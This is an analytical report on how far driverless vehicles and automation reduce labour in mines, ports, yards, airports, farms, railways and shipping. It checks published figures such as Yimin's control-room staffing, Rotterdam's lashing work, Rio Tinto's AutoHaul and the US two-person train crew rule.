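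A peer-reviewed study of Yimin in *Communications Engineering*, by Chen and colleagues, is better evidence, though it tested a system the researchers were proposing. Langford reports that loading and unloading became about 10% more efficient, fuel use per tonne fell by more than 12%, and the maximum number of runs a truck could make in a day rose by 35%. Part of the gain came from eliminating about two hours a day of shift changes. Going from 22 working hours to 24 adds only 9%, so most of the 35% must have come from elsewhere, such as less queuing and higher speed limits (up 33% for empty trucks and 10% for full ones). The 35% is also a maximum, and a mine's output rises by that much only if its shovels and crushers can keep up.

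Tonnes moved are a better check on output than truck counts. Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, converted 78 ordinary trucks from two manufacturers to run without drivers. They had moved over 250 million tonnes by November 2025 and over 500 million a year later, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Each truck therefore moved about 3.2 million tonnes in the year between those milestones. If each load is 250 tonnes, every truck delivered a load about every 40 minutes, day and night. The milestones are rounded, but the trucks could not have moved this much if they had been parked much of the time.

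### Yimin without drivers

The 100 electric trucks that started work at the Yimin mine in May 2025 have no cabs, so nobody can drive them from on board. Tech Edition's *The future of mining* (2025) reports that 24 people in a control room now do the work of more than 1,000 drivers.

The comparison is wrong because the mine's 1,200 drivers ran nearly 300 trucks. At four drivers a truck, the 100 driverless trucks replaced about 400 drivers. This fits the coal association's estimate that 100 driverless trucks save 40 million yuan a year in wages, or a believable 100,000 yuan per driver. Going from 400 people to 24 is a cut of 94%. If 24 is the number on each of four shifts, the staff is 96 and the cut is 76%. The cut would also be smaller if the old trucks carried more than the new ones. The diesel trucks in the early trials carried 172 tonnes, so about 52 of them, with some 210 drivers, could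 match the new fleet's payload.

Machines swap the batteries in five or six minutes, and over 98% of swaps succeed. Huawei says the fleet saves 15,000 tonnes of diesel a year, which implies that each truck uses very roughly 2,000 kWh a day. That is four or five swaps of its 568 kWh battery, or about 450 swaps a day for the fleet. A 2% failure rate would mean nine failures a day, and a person presumably has to deal with most of them.

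The figure of 24 also excludes most of the work in a mine. Mining Technology divides open-pit mining into drilling, blasting, loading, transport and waste disposal, and the trucks automate the transport and some of the disposal.

| Work that remains | Who usually does it |
|---|---|
| Drilling blast holes | Operators, though some large mines have automatic drills |
| Blasting | Crews who place explosives, clear the pit and check for charges that failed |
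| Digging and loading | An operator in the shovel, or at a remote desk in a few mines |
| Grading and watering roads | Drivers, though Komatsu now offers driverless water trucks |
| Changing tyres | Mechanics with a lifting machine. The largest tyres are about 4 metres tall |
| Repairing trucks and chargers | Mechanics and electricians |

Digging alone probably takes more people than the control room. If one excavator can keep six trucks busy, 100 trucks need about 17 excavators, which take 68 people at four operators each. Yimin also still had to staff its other trucks, and Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans* mentions a plan to reach 300 driverless trucks within three years. Wang Danshi of the coal association expects a few leading mines to extend automation to drills, shovels and bulldozers over the next few years. A Chinese review of the industry, *Green, safe, efficient and low-carbon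 development path of open-pit coal mines* (2026), lists unmanned-mine technology among the problems still hard to solve.

Yimin therefore has driverless haulage but is not an unmanned mine. The haulage result is still impressive, and it is directly relevant to power supply because the mine produces coal. A strike or an evacuation would stop production at the shovels, even if every truck were ready to drive.

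### A container's path through a terminal

A container arriving by sea passes through four stages. A quay crane lifts it off the ship, a vehicle carries it to the storage yard, a stacking crane puts it in a pile, and a lorry takes it out through the gate. Containers for export go the other way. ECT's Delta terminal in Rotterdam was the first to automate the middle two stages, in 1993. The table shows the usual arrangement at five newer terminals, based on their operators' descriptions in recent years.

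| Terminal | Quay crane | Quay to yard | Stacking crane | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qingdao, Qianwan | Partly automatic, with remote operators | Driverless | Automatic | Automatic checks |
| Tianjin, Section C | Partly automatic, with remote operators | Driverless | Automatic, with remote help | Automatic checks |
| Shanghai, Yangshan Phase IV | Partly automatic, with remote operators | Driverless | Automatic, with remote help | Automatic checks |
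| Rotterdam, Maasvlakte II | Partly automatic, with remote operators | Driverless | Automatic, with remote help | Automatic checks |
| Long Beach Container Terminal, California | Operator in the cab for the lift from the ship | Driverless | Automatic, with remote help | Automatic checks, with clerks for exceptions |

The yard is easier to automate than the quay because the vehicles have it to themselves and the software tracks every container. Quay cranes have to lower each box onto four small corner fittings while the ship moves with the tide, the wind and its own changing load, so a remote operator often handles the last few metres. Yard cranes can need similar help when they load a lorry, because the driver may have parked crookedly. Automatic checks at the gate use cameras to read the container's number and the licence plate, but a person still drives nearly all of the lorries.

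### Why lashing resists automation

Containers on a ship's deck can be stacked nine or more high and must stay in place in a storm. Steel twistlocks, each the size of a large fist, join the corners of each box to the one below. Dockworkers called lashers then fix long steel rods diagonally across the lower boxes and tighten them with turnbuckles. Boxes in the hold mostly need no lashing because vertical steel guides keep them in place.

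Terminals have made progress in automating twistlock removal. Many types of twistlock stay attached to the container when the crane lifts it, and someone has to take them off before it goes to the yard. Because this happens at a fixed spot on the quay or on the crane, it suits a robot, and Qingdao and Tianjin have both used robots for it. The robots still have to recognise dozens of lock designs, and some locks are bent or rusty.

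The rods are much harder to automate. They are several metres long and weigh as much as a full suitcase, and the lasher works from a narrow walkway on a ship that the terminal doesn't own. The layout and the wear on the fittings vary from ship to ship. A robot would have to board the ship, find the right fittings, often in rain or the dark, and tighten every turnbuckle enough, because containers can be lost at sea if the lashing is loose. A port can rebuild its yard to suit a machine, as a mine can rebuild its roads, but making lashing easier for a robot would mean changing thousands of ships. Shipowners have little reason to pay for that, since most of the saving would go to the terminals.

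### Whether automated terminals move more boxes

Qingdao has announced average rates of about 60 container moves per hour for each quay crane, roughly double what many ordinary terminals achieve. These are records set on particular ships, and the port chose which to publish. Huawei, which supplied much of Tianjin's system, reports an average of about 39 there.

Broader comparisons are less favourable to automation. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) found that automated ports had cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but were 7% to 15% less productive. The International Transport Forum, a transport policy body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Both studies are several years old and draw heavily on earlier European and American terminals, so they probably understate the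 performance of the newest Chinese ones. The World Bank's port ranking for 2023, based on how long ships spend in port, put Yangshan first and Salalah, a conventional port in Oman, second. Yangshan's score also covers its older terminals, which have drivers.

Productivity could fall after automation partly because a good crane driver improvises when a box is in the wrong place, while an automatic yard may stop until somebody corrects the box's recorded location. A terminal owner might reasonably accept slower cranes, because the terminal can still make money by running at night for nearly the same cost as during the day and stacking boxes more tightly.

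The evidence on jobs comes mostly from the two sides of a labour dispute. A 2022 study by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, which the West Coast employers' association commissioned, found that paid hours at the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had grown faster than at the others. The Economic Roundtable, a research group working with union funding, estimated the same year that automation there had removed 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both could be right, because a terminal that starts handling many more boxes can employ more people and still need far fewer than a conventional terminal would for the same boxes.

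### The 2025 dockworkers' contract

Members of the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024, with automation one of the main issues. They ratified a new six-year contract in February 2025. It raises basic pay by about 62%, to $63 an hour, and runs until 30 September 2030.

The contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. It allows semi-automated equipment, such as stacking cranes that move by themselves until a remote operator takes over to load a lorry. According to press accounts, employers who add such cranes must hire at least one union worker for each. Keeping an operator on each crane around the clock would take four or five people, so a terminal can still save labour under this rule.

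Higher pay makes automation more attractive, so the ban will probably matter more in 2030 than it did in 2025. The ban doesn't cover the West Coast, where a different union's contract has let employers automate since 2008, which is how Long Beach got driverless vehicles. It also wouldn't forbid most of Rotterdam's automation, because remote operators there still handle the difficult lifts.

### One ship at Rotterdam

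If a ship exchanges 3,000 containers at a Maasvlakte II terminal and five quay cranes each make 30 moves an hour, the job takes 20 hours. The staffing levels below are assumed, and both cases use the same cranes at the same speed.

| Work | Conventional terminal, hours | Automated terminal, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operating quay cranes, one person each | 100 | 100 |
| Driving between quay and yard, five people per crane | 500 | 0 |
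| Operating yard cranes, two people per quay crane | 200 | 0 |
| Remote help loading 1,500 lorries, two minutes each | 0 | 50 |
| Lashing and twistlocks, five people per crane | 500 | 500 |
| Maintenance and supervision, ten people | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,500 | 850 |

In this example, automation removes 43% of the work, and the share spent on lashing and twistlocks rises from a third to nearly 60%. If robots also handled the twistlocks, removing two people per crane, the total would fall to 650 hours, including 300 hours of lashing. Neither column includes the lorry drivers outside the gate.

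Rotterdam's lashers went on strike over pay for several days in October 2025. The driverless vehicles and automatic stacking cranes were in working order, but the terminals could not handle seagoing container ships without lashers, and dozens of vessels had to wait.

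## Yards, airports, farms and industrial sites

As with mines and ports, the main advantage of warehouse yards, airports, farms and factories is that the operator can change the site to suit driverless vehicles. How much this helps depends on who controls access, how mixed the traffic is, how fast the vehicles go, and what people have to connect by hand. The speeds below are typical.

| Site | Who controls access | Traffic | Speed | What needs connecting |
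|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse yard | The operator, though outside lorry drivers come and go | Lorries, yard trucks, people on foot | 15–25 km/h | Air and electric lines on every trailer |
| Airport apron | The airport, through passes and driving permits | Aircraft, fuel tankers, buses, ground crew | 15–25 km/h | Baggage trailers, and containers going into the aircraft |
| Farm field | The farmer, often without a fence | Almost none | 8–16 km/h | Implements, fuel, seed and chemicals |
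| Ceiling tracks in a chip plant | The plant's owner | Only other carriers | Up to about 18 km/h | Nothing by hand |

### Moving a trailer from gate to dock

A yard truck is a short tractor that shuttles trailers around a site. Moving one trailer takes six steps.

1. A long-haul driver checks in at the gate, parks the trailer in a space, uncouples it and leaves.
2. Yard software picks a dock door and sends a yard truck.
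3. The truck reverses under the trailer until its coupling plate locks onto the trailer's steel pin. Yard trucks can raise the plate, so nobody has to wind up the trailer's legs.
4. Someone or something connects the air line. A parked trailer's brakes stay locked until compressed air releases them.
5. The truck reverses the trailer up to the dock. If the trailer has swing doors, somebody usually has to open them first.
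6. Warehouse workers unload the trailer and close the dock door, and a yard truck takes the trailer away.

Reversing a trailer is harder than driving forwards because small errors in its angle grow quickly. During the short drive to the dock, trucks from ISEE, one of the main American developers, learn how each trailer behaves. The company told FreightWaves (*How private yards became autonomous trucking's most promising frontier*) that its trucks park correctly on the first attempt more than 98% of the time.

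Connecting the air line to the trailer took longer to automate. People connect or disconnect these lines about six billion times a year worldwide, according to FreightWaves' *Outrider puts the (robotic) arm to autonomous yard trucks*. The fittings are fairly standard, but their position and condition vary from trailer to trailer. In 2022, Outrider, a Colorado company, introduced a robotic arm that uses sensors to find the fittings and connects to them without changes to the trailer.

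ISEE also has an arm, and its engineers are still working on how it handles unusual lighting and types of fitting. As alternatives, ISEE offers a permanent attachment for companies that own their trailers and a magnetic adapter that goes under the trailer while it is in the yard and takes about half a minute to fit or remove.

If people fitted the adapters in a yard that receives 200 trailers a day, the work would take 3.3 hours plus walking time. Moving each trailer twice, at ten minutes a move, would take human drivers 67 hours. Driverless trucks would therefore save most of the labour even if people still fitted the adapters.

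People on site still do some jobs. Outrider's system notifies them when debris blocks a parking space, a dock door needs closing or a truck is due for maintenance, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Remote specialists handle problems that neither the truck nor the site staff can solve.

### How many yard trucks run without drivers

ISEE had more than 20 trucks at customer sites in mid-2026, making "thousands" of moves a week. If that means 3,000, each truck makes about 150 moves a week, which is 25 hours of work at ten minutes a move. TICO, which builds the trucks ISEE uses, has tens of thousands of yard trucks in service in the United States, so ISEE's fleet is at most about 0.1% of TICO's total. ISEE is aiming for serial production in 2027 and orders for hundreds of trucks.

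ISEE's total number of moves is much less certain. In the Business Wire version of their April 2025 announcement, ISEE and TICO claimed "hundreds of thousands" of driverless moves, but Power Progress reported the same announcement with a figure of over 50,000. The lower figure is more plausible because ISEE had announced its first fully driverless operations only 14 months earlier. Even 200,000 moves would have required more than 3,000 a week from the start, probably with a smaller fleet than in 2026.

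Outrider had driverless operations with selected customers in 2025 and was taking orders for 2026 and 2027, according to Automated Warehouse's *Outrider debuts safety system for autonomous trailer yards*. In October 2026 the yard operator YMX signed a five-year agreement to run Outrider's system on its electric trucks. Borrás (2026), in *Autonomous Orange*, calls the same deal a pilot. Outrider says its customers run a fifth of all yard tractors, but that figure doesn't show how many of those tractors drive themselves.

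Venti Technologies says its autonomous fleet has travelled 500,000 miles, moved 340,000 containers and worked around the clock without drivers for two and a half years (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Venti Technologies reports autonomous vehicle fleet surpasses 500,000 miles and 340,000 containers*). If the fleet moved all the containers in that period, it averaged about 370 a day. In July 2026 the company announced that it was expanding into major American rail yards (Guthrie, 2026, *Venti expands driverless logistics operations to major U.S. rail yards*). A fourth developer, Forterra, was testing an autonomous tractor with the manufacturer Kalmar at distribution centres and planned full production by late 2026 (FreightWaves, *Kalmar and Forterra announce autonomous terminal tractor*).

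### Baggage and cargo tractors at airports

Hong Kong has by far the largest driverless airport fleet in this table.

| Airport | Driverless fleet | Does anyone ride along? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | More than 56 tractors, eight patrol cars and six staff buses | No |
| Changi, Singapore | Two tractors in January 2026, with six more due that year and 24 in all by 2027 | No, but a remote operator watches them |
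| Dubai World Central | Six tractors from July 2025 | At launch the operator rated them Level 3, which needs a person ready to take over |

The Hong Kong figures come from International Airport Review's *Hong Kong Airport leads world with autonomous vehicle fleet*, the Changi ones from ACI Asia-Pacific's *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous tractors* (2026), and the Dubai fleet size from the Dubai Media Office's *dnata rolls out autonomous vehicles in airport operations*.

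Hong Kong International Airport's first driverless tractor began carrying baggage in December 2019, after more than a year and a half of testing, according to the airport. By October 2022 there were 20, working around the clock on routine runs while human drivers did the more complicated jobs (Air Cargo News, *Hong Kong International Airport utilises autonomous tractors for cargo transport*, 2022). The tractors now drive themselves to a handover area after each task, and the airport has recently automated their charging (Leung, *Hong Kong's autonomous vehicle fleet for airport operations sets global standard*).

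The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore has published the most detailed rules for removing the driver. Its *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025) requires a new type of vehicle to pass through five stages of testing, totalling about 41,000 km, with a driver aboard throughout. In the longest stage, it must cover 27,500 km in live traffic, with a load, without contributing to an incident or needing a person to prevent one. A type that has already worked safely at other airports can follow a shorter process of at least 12 weeks with a driver, then at least eight more with both a driver and a remote control centre. Trials under this shorter process may not use the runways or taxiways.

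The vehicle must pass a separate rain test by working for two hours in rain of at least 36 mm an hour and for half an hour in rain of at least 60 mm an hour. Until then, it may run with nobody aboard in dry weather but needs a driver in wet weather.

The 27,500 km figure is calculated in the same way as RAND's 275 million miles. Driving that far without an incident gives 95% confidence that the vehicle's rate is below 0.109 incidents per 1,000 km. A fleet just under that limit could have more than 300 incidents over the 3 million km that Hong Kong's vehicles have driven. The test is therefore fairly lenient, though at these speeds most incidents would be minor.

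Changi uses remote assistance, in which an operator can tell a vehicle to proceed or stop, and the vehicle should check that the command is safe before carrying it out. The regulator does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise, provided that person can show it is safe. One of the first remote operators had driven a baggage tractor the year before (Siow, in *Opening Address by Mr Jeffrey Siow, Acting Minister for Transport*).

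People still load the aircraft. In an April 2025 trial in Hong Kong, a tractor drove cargo ready for loading from the cargo terminal to the apron, according to Cathay Cargo's *First end-to-end trial of Autonomous Electric Tractors* (2025). An operator then raises each container on a lifting platform, and handlers guide it into the hold and lock it to the floor. On smaller jets, people usually stack the bags by hand. If a wide-body jet needs two tractor drivers and eight loaders for 90 minutes, driverless tractors would remove three of the 15 hours of work, or 20%. Changi's operator describes loading, the "last mile", as more difficult to automate and wants its former drivers to do it.

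### Tillage, spraying and grain carts

Fields are much simpler to drive in than airport aprons, and for more than twenty years satellite steering has kept tractors in a straight line with a driver aboard. In 2022 Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, showed a tractor that tills with no one in the cab. Pairs of cameras detect obstacles on all sides, and if the software can't identify something, the tractor stops and a person checks the image. Deere introduced a second version with 16 cameras in 2025 and plans to have a driverless system for corn and soya by 2030.

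The farmer still drives the tractor to the field, attaches the implement, sets the field's boundaries and starts the job from a phone. Someone also has to refuel the tractor and clear the implement when crop residue clogs it.

At harvest, a tractor pulls a grain cart alongside the moving combine to collect its grain, then takes the grain to a lorry at the edge of the field. Kits from Raven and PTx Trimble let the tractor do this with nobody aboard, on the combine driver's command. In a crew of one combine driver, one cart driver and two lorry drivers, this removes one of the four jobs for the few weeks of harvest.

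Orchard spraying has gone further. GUSS, a Californian company that Deere bought outright in August 2025, makes sprayers with no cab, and one person in a pickup can supervise up to eight of them. Supervising eight adds 0.125 support hours per vehicle-hour, not counting the work of refilling the tanks. By the time of the purchase, more than 250 GUSS machines were in use and had run about 500,000 hours in total, or roughly 2,000 hours each, which puts them well past the trial stage.

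Other farm figures are easy to misread:

- Deere's See & Spray, which uses cameras to spray only the weeds, covered more than 5 million acres in 2025, but with an operator in the cab.
- Deere also sells "autonomy-ready" tractors, which have the wiring and backup systems but may never run without a driver. There seems to be no public count of the ones that do. Even 1,000 would be about 0.025% of the roughly four million tractors on American farms.
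- The drone maker DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. The drones fly their rows automatically, but a crew stays beside the field to swap batteries and refill the tanks.

### Forklifts, heavy works and chip plants

Factories have used driverless carriers since the 1950s, when the first ones followed wires. Modern driverless forklifts navigate with laser scanners and a stored map. They can move standard pallets between known places all day, but may need a person's help with a pallet that is broken or was left at an angle.

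Driverless vehicles suit heavy industry because its loads are large and uniform. Steelworks use them to carry coils that can weigh 20 or 30 tonnes. In the late 2010s, BASF introduced driverless vehicles at its Ludwigshafen chemical works to carry tank containers along the site's own roads. BASF expected the trip from the rail terminal to a loading station to take about an hour, compared with 22 hours by rail shunting. Workers still have to connect the hoses that fill and empty the tanks.

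Chip plants have automated both the movement and the handling of wafers, which travel in sealed boxes that hold up to 25 wafers and weigh about 9 kg when full. A carrier runs along a track on the ceiling, stops above a machine and lowers the box onto three pins, which fit into grooves in the box's base. The carrier and the machine exchange signals to confirm that the box has arrived. A large plant has hundreds of these carriers, and a wafer may take several hundred rides over two or three months.

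Automated handling works in chip plants because chip companies and their suppliers agreed on the box, the pins and the signals before they built the first plants for 300 mm wafers, around 2000. They did so because workers could not safely lift 9 kg boxes all day, and dropping one box of advanced wafers can cost several hundred thousand dollars. By contrast, the trailers in freight yards belong to thousands of companies, and no single yard can make them all change their air fittings. Even chip plants still need technicians to repair the machines, replace worn parts and free stuck carriers, and the finished wafers leave in a lorry with a driver.

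### Telling a pilot from routine use

The first thing to check is how many hours a day the vehicles work. Hong Kong's tractors covered 3 million km in about six years. If the fleet averaged 30 vehicles, each drove roughly 46 km a day, which takes a little over two hours at 20 km/h. They probably drive more now, because the early years included the pandemic, but "around the clock" evidently describes when they are available. They presumably spend much of the rest of their time waiting for people to load and unload.

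Renewals are better evidence than first contracts, because a customer who renews has seen the machine work. UISEE, which supplies Hong Kong's tractors, has begun working with 17 airports in China and three abroad, but it also leases vehicles for a few months to customers who want to try them before buying, so the airport count could include trials. Hong Kong's airport expanded its fleet from 20 tractors to more than 56, which is much stronger evidence because it already knew the system.

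The third check is whether the site has withdrawn staff. If a driver still sits in the tractor or walks beside it, the site has saved no labour. If the driver has moved to a control room, the saving depends on how many vehicles that person watches. One remote operator for Changi's first two tractors would mean 0.5 support hours per vehicle-hour, while one for all 24 would mean about 0.04. Airports and yard operators rarely publish the number of drivers per shift before and after automation, which would show how much labour they saved.

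### From fenced sites to open roads

ISEE went in the opposite direction, from the road to the yard. In 2018 its trucks could drive for hours between Dallas and Houston without anyone intervening, but the company gave up on highways that year because running a safe service was much harder than giving a demonstration. A yard truck with a fault can stop where it is, while a freeway truck has to reach a safe shoulder first. At 15 mph, with one second to react and the same braking as a highway truck, a yard truck needs about 38 feet to stop, compared with about 340 feet at 60 mph. Yards also have no fast traffic that might hit a stopped truck.

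Site owners also adapt their sites to help driverless vehicles operate. Changi painted zones on the ground and labelled its tractors so that staff would recognise them. Singapore's guidance suggests traffic lights, sensors or marshals at blind spots, and wireless stations along the routes. On public roads, a freight company would have to persuade a highway authority to install such equipment, probably over hundreds of miles.

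Legal permission is easier to get in some places than in others. In Estonia, Fernride got its driverless port tractors certified under European machinery law, which is meant for equipment rather than road traffic (FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe*). Singapore asks for much the same evidence at airports as on roads. LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the requirements for driverless use on roads, which include a year's record with several vehicles, a closed-circuit test and an assessment of the remote operators. But experience in one setting doesn't count fully in the other. Singapore's aviation regulator asks for at least 46,000 km from a vehicle type that has worked at other airports, and at least 100,000 km plus a separate safety assessment from one that has worked only on roads.

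Hong Kong's airport planned to run its first driverless buses outside the restricted area in 2026 (Chen (2026), in *Hong Kong Airport To Launch Landside Autonomous Bus Service This Year*). It chose to start with passengers, who can board without a loading crew.

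## Reducing crews on freight trains, ships and cargo aircraft

Removing the crews of freight trains and ships would save far less labour than removing truck drivers, because these crews are already small for the freight they move. Two people on an American freight train move several thousand tonnes, and about 22 people can take 120,000 tonnes across an ocean, whereas an airport tractor driver moves a few tonnes at a time. Removing the crews would also remove the people who fix the train or ship when it breaks down.

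### Crew-hours per tonne-kilometre

Crew-hours per tonne-kilometre is a fairer measure than the number of people aboard, which makes a ship look wasteful next to a truck. A tonne-kilometre is one tonne moved one kilometre. The measure equals the number of people at work divided by the product of load and speed. The loads and speeds below are typical round figures.

| | Load, tonnes | Speed, km/h | People at work | Crew-hours per million tonne-km |
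|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 20 | 80 | 1 | 625 |
| American freight train | 3,500 | 40 | 2 | 14 |
| Large container ship | 120,000 | 30 | 9 of the 22 aboard | 2.5 |

The ship's figure is based on each crew member working ten hours a day. The table leaves out empty return trips and time in port. Including them could easily double any of the figures but couldn't close the 45-fold gap between the truck and the train.

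Shipping a container holding 10 tonnes 20,000 km from Shanghai to Rotterdam takes about half an hour of crew work, while trucking it 200 km inland takes two and a half hours of a driver's work.

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The best example of a freight railway without drivers is AutoHaul, which the mining company Rio Tinto runs in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Rio Tinto made the system fully operational in June 2019. The trains are 2.4 km long and serve 16 mines over 1,700 km of track. Each has three locomotives and carries about 28,000 tonnes of iron ore, according to the company.

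Controllers in Perth set the route of each Rio Tinto driverless train from 1,500 km away. Computers on the train and in the control room then drive it through 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The controllers can watch through cameras on the locomotives and at the crossings.

The average return trip is about 800 km and takes 40 hours, including loading and dumping, according to Robotics & Automation News (2018). With one driver aboard throughout, that would be 3.6 crew-hours per million tonne-kilometres, a quarter of the figure for the American train. Rio Tinto ships roughly 330 million tonnes a year from the Pilbara, or about 11,800 trainloads. Driving them all would take about 470,000 hours a year, the work of about 260 full-time drivers.

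According to Mining.com's *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*, the system cost A$1.37 billion, which is over A$5 million for each of those drivers. Savings on wages alone would take decades to repay that. The company probably gained more from trains no longer stopping to change drivers. It also avoids almost 1.5 million km a year of road trips to take drivers to and from trains.

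The trains' total distance by late 2026 is probably around 70 million km, since they make 11,800 trips a year and cover over 9 million km annually. Rail Skills Hub, an Australian government site, gives a total of only 4.5 million km since 2019, the same figure Mining.com reported at the launch that year. The site equates this distance to "60 times to the moon and back", but it is about six return trips.

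When a train breaks down, the controllers can see it but can't repair it remotely. Somebody has to travel to the train, and walking its length takes half an hour each way. Rio Tinto can manage this because it owns the mines, the track and the port, and keeps maintenance staff in the region. In May 2024 one of its driverless trains hit stationary wagons near Karratha and derailed, though nobody was hurt.

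### The American two-person rule

American freight trains had crews of around five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling. The engineer drives, while the conductor keeps track of the wagons, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. TTD's *Georgia Central Petition for One Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), a submission from a federation of transport unions, also cites derailments and working with the emergency services as reasons for a second person.

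In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, made two-person train crews the default. Small railways can use one person if they notify the agency and either have already done so for at least two years or carry no hazardous materials on those trains. The largest railways need the agency's approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. Six railways and two trade groups sued, and on 11 August 2026 a court rejected all their arguments, so the rule stands. They had argued that the FRA ignored the cost of the extra labour. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the court discounted that cost partly because the agency might approve one-person crews.

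Both sides overstate the safety evidence on one-person crews. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) concluded in 2019 that its accident data did not show them to be less safe. The 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, revived the issue when a runaway train with a one-person crew killed 47 people. The driver had parked the train for the night and left, so nobody was aboard. A second person might have set more handbrakes, so the accident is stronger evidence for having two people park a train than for having two people drive it.

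The large railways say that hundreds of smaller ones already run one-person crews successfully, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. Small railways usually run shorter, slower trains, so their record is a poor guide to running a two-mile train in the Rockies. Europe is a better comparison, because one driver has been the norm there for decades, with signalling systems that can stop the train automatically (Railway News' *U.S. House Approves Two-Person Crew Mandate US Freight Rail* (2026)).

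The railways want the Trump administration to repeal the two-person crew rule, while Congress may write it into law. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to add a two-person requirement to the BUILD America 250 Act, which would also allow warning beacons on driverless trucks. President Trump backed the amendment (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). The whole House had not yet voted on it. In August the Senate voted instead to extend the existing transport law until 11 December (Jeans-Gail, *Senate Manages to Fumble Punting on Extension of Rail & Transit*, 2026).

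Two small railways, Georgia Central and First Coast, have applied to run one-person crews, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026). If every American freight train dropped to one person, this would save about 7 crew-hours per million tonne-kilometres, or about 1% of the driver-hours trucks need to do the same work.

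### Self-propelled wagons

Automating rail would save more labour if it took containers off trucks. Parallel Systems, a Californian company, builds battery-powered rail vehicles for this purpose. Two vehicles carry one container, and several containers can travel as a group without being coupled. A small group could therefore serve customers who don't have enough freight for a train.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Program Approval* (2025) allows a seven-phase trial of Parallel Systems' autonomous rail vehicles on 160 miles of track in Georgia. Trained staff must operate the vehicles, the railways must have a safe way to move one that fails, and somebody must stop traffic at every level crossing. In the first phase, the vehicles ran just 90 miles, all on a two-mile stretch (Trains' *Parallel Systems shifts into second phase of testing on G&W in Georgia*). The next phase covered 30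 miles of line with 43 crossings (Stagl, *GW Parallel Systems begin second round of autonomous vehicle tests*). If each crossing took a worker 15 minutes, including the drive to the next one, a single run would need nearly 11 hours of human work. A truck driver would cover the distance in under an hour. Regular service would presumably drop the requirement for someone to stop traffic, so the trial can test the vehicles but provides little evidence of how much labour they would need.

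Parallel Systems (2026) announced in October that it had raised over $100 million to commercialise the system. Intramotev, a rival from St. Louis, has already sold self-propelled wagons for use on closed loops at mines and plants, where federal rail rules don't apply. The first federally regulated use of Intramotev's wagons will be on a city-owned railway in Columbia, Missouri, with a $16 million federal grant (Progressive Railroading, *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars*, 2026).

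### What a ship's crew does

Steering is a small part of the work on a ship.

| Work | What the crew does | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Officers take turns to look out for other ships, day and night | Cameras, radar and a navigator ashore |
| Mooring | Crew pass heavy lines to the quay and tighten them | Robot arms, if the port installs them |
| Engine repair | Engineers clean filters, replace pumps and restart failed generators | Duplicate machinery, and repairs in port |
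| Firefighting | Crew find the fire, seal the space and cool what is around it | Fixed gas and water systems, with nobody to check that the fire is out |
| Cargo care | Crew tighten loose lashings and fix refrigerated containers | Sensors can report the problem but not fix it |

Repairs by the crew are hardest to give up on long voyages. A mechanic can reach a stranded truck in an hour or two, while a ship in the middle of the Pacific may be five days from a port. Backup machinery helps, but it can fail too. A crew can't always prevent an accident either. When the container ship Dali lost power near Baltimore in March 2024, its crew restored it, but the power failed again and the ship brought down the Key Bridge.

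Shipowners still have reasons to try reducing crews. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that helps develop autonomous ships, cites a 2021 industry forecast that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Crews can also get trapped. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) meeting that adopted rules for autonomous ships also asked governments to help evacuate seafarers from the Persian Gulf.

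### Norwegian, Japanese and Chinese ships

Yara Birkeland, the most famous autonomous ship, still has a crew, although in 2017 its backers planned for it to sail by itself by 2020. The electric container ship carries fertiliser between two Norwegian ports about 13 km apart.

| Ship | Work | People aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland (Norway) | Fertiliser in containers | Five at first, then three, with two planned |
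| Marit (Norway) | Food trailers across the Oslofjord | Two in mid-2026 |
| Eidsvaag Pioner (Norway) | Fish feed, on a 13-hour test voyage | Crew aboard |
| Suzaku (Japan) | Containers, on a 790 km trial in 2022 | Crew aboard |
| Zhi Fei (China) | Containers between terminals near Qingdao | Crew aboard |

Kongsberg, which supplies the technology for Yara Birkeland, gives the ship's crew numbers in *The first electric autonomous ship ever*. Robot arms moor the ship, and Kongsberg sends engineers from its shore centre in Horten to fix faults, an arrangement that works on a 13 km route.

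Ship crews are shrinking one job at a time. The shore centre got approval to do the engineer's job for one ship in July 2025 and for two in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. By mid-2026 three ships were sailing without a chief engineer, while one engineer ashore watched all of them. If each ship had carried three people, the total fell from nine to seven, counting the engineer ashore, a cut of 22%. SINTEF says the navigator should move ashore next, and then the captain. If one shore team of three ran all three ships, the cut would be 67%. But SINTEF describes handing ships over to another team when several have trouble at once, so the saving would be smaller.

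Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation funds, ran a trial of the ship Suzaku through some of the country's busiest waters. Software steered for more than 97% of the voyage. China's Zhi Fei, which entered service in 2022, can sail with a crew, by remote control or by itself, though having the last two modes doesn't mean that it sails with nobody on board.

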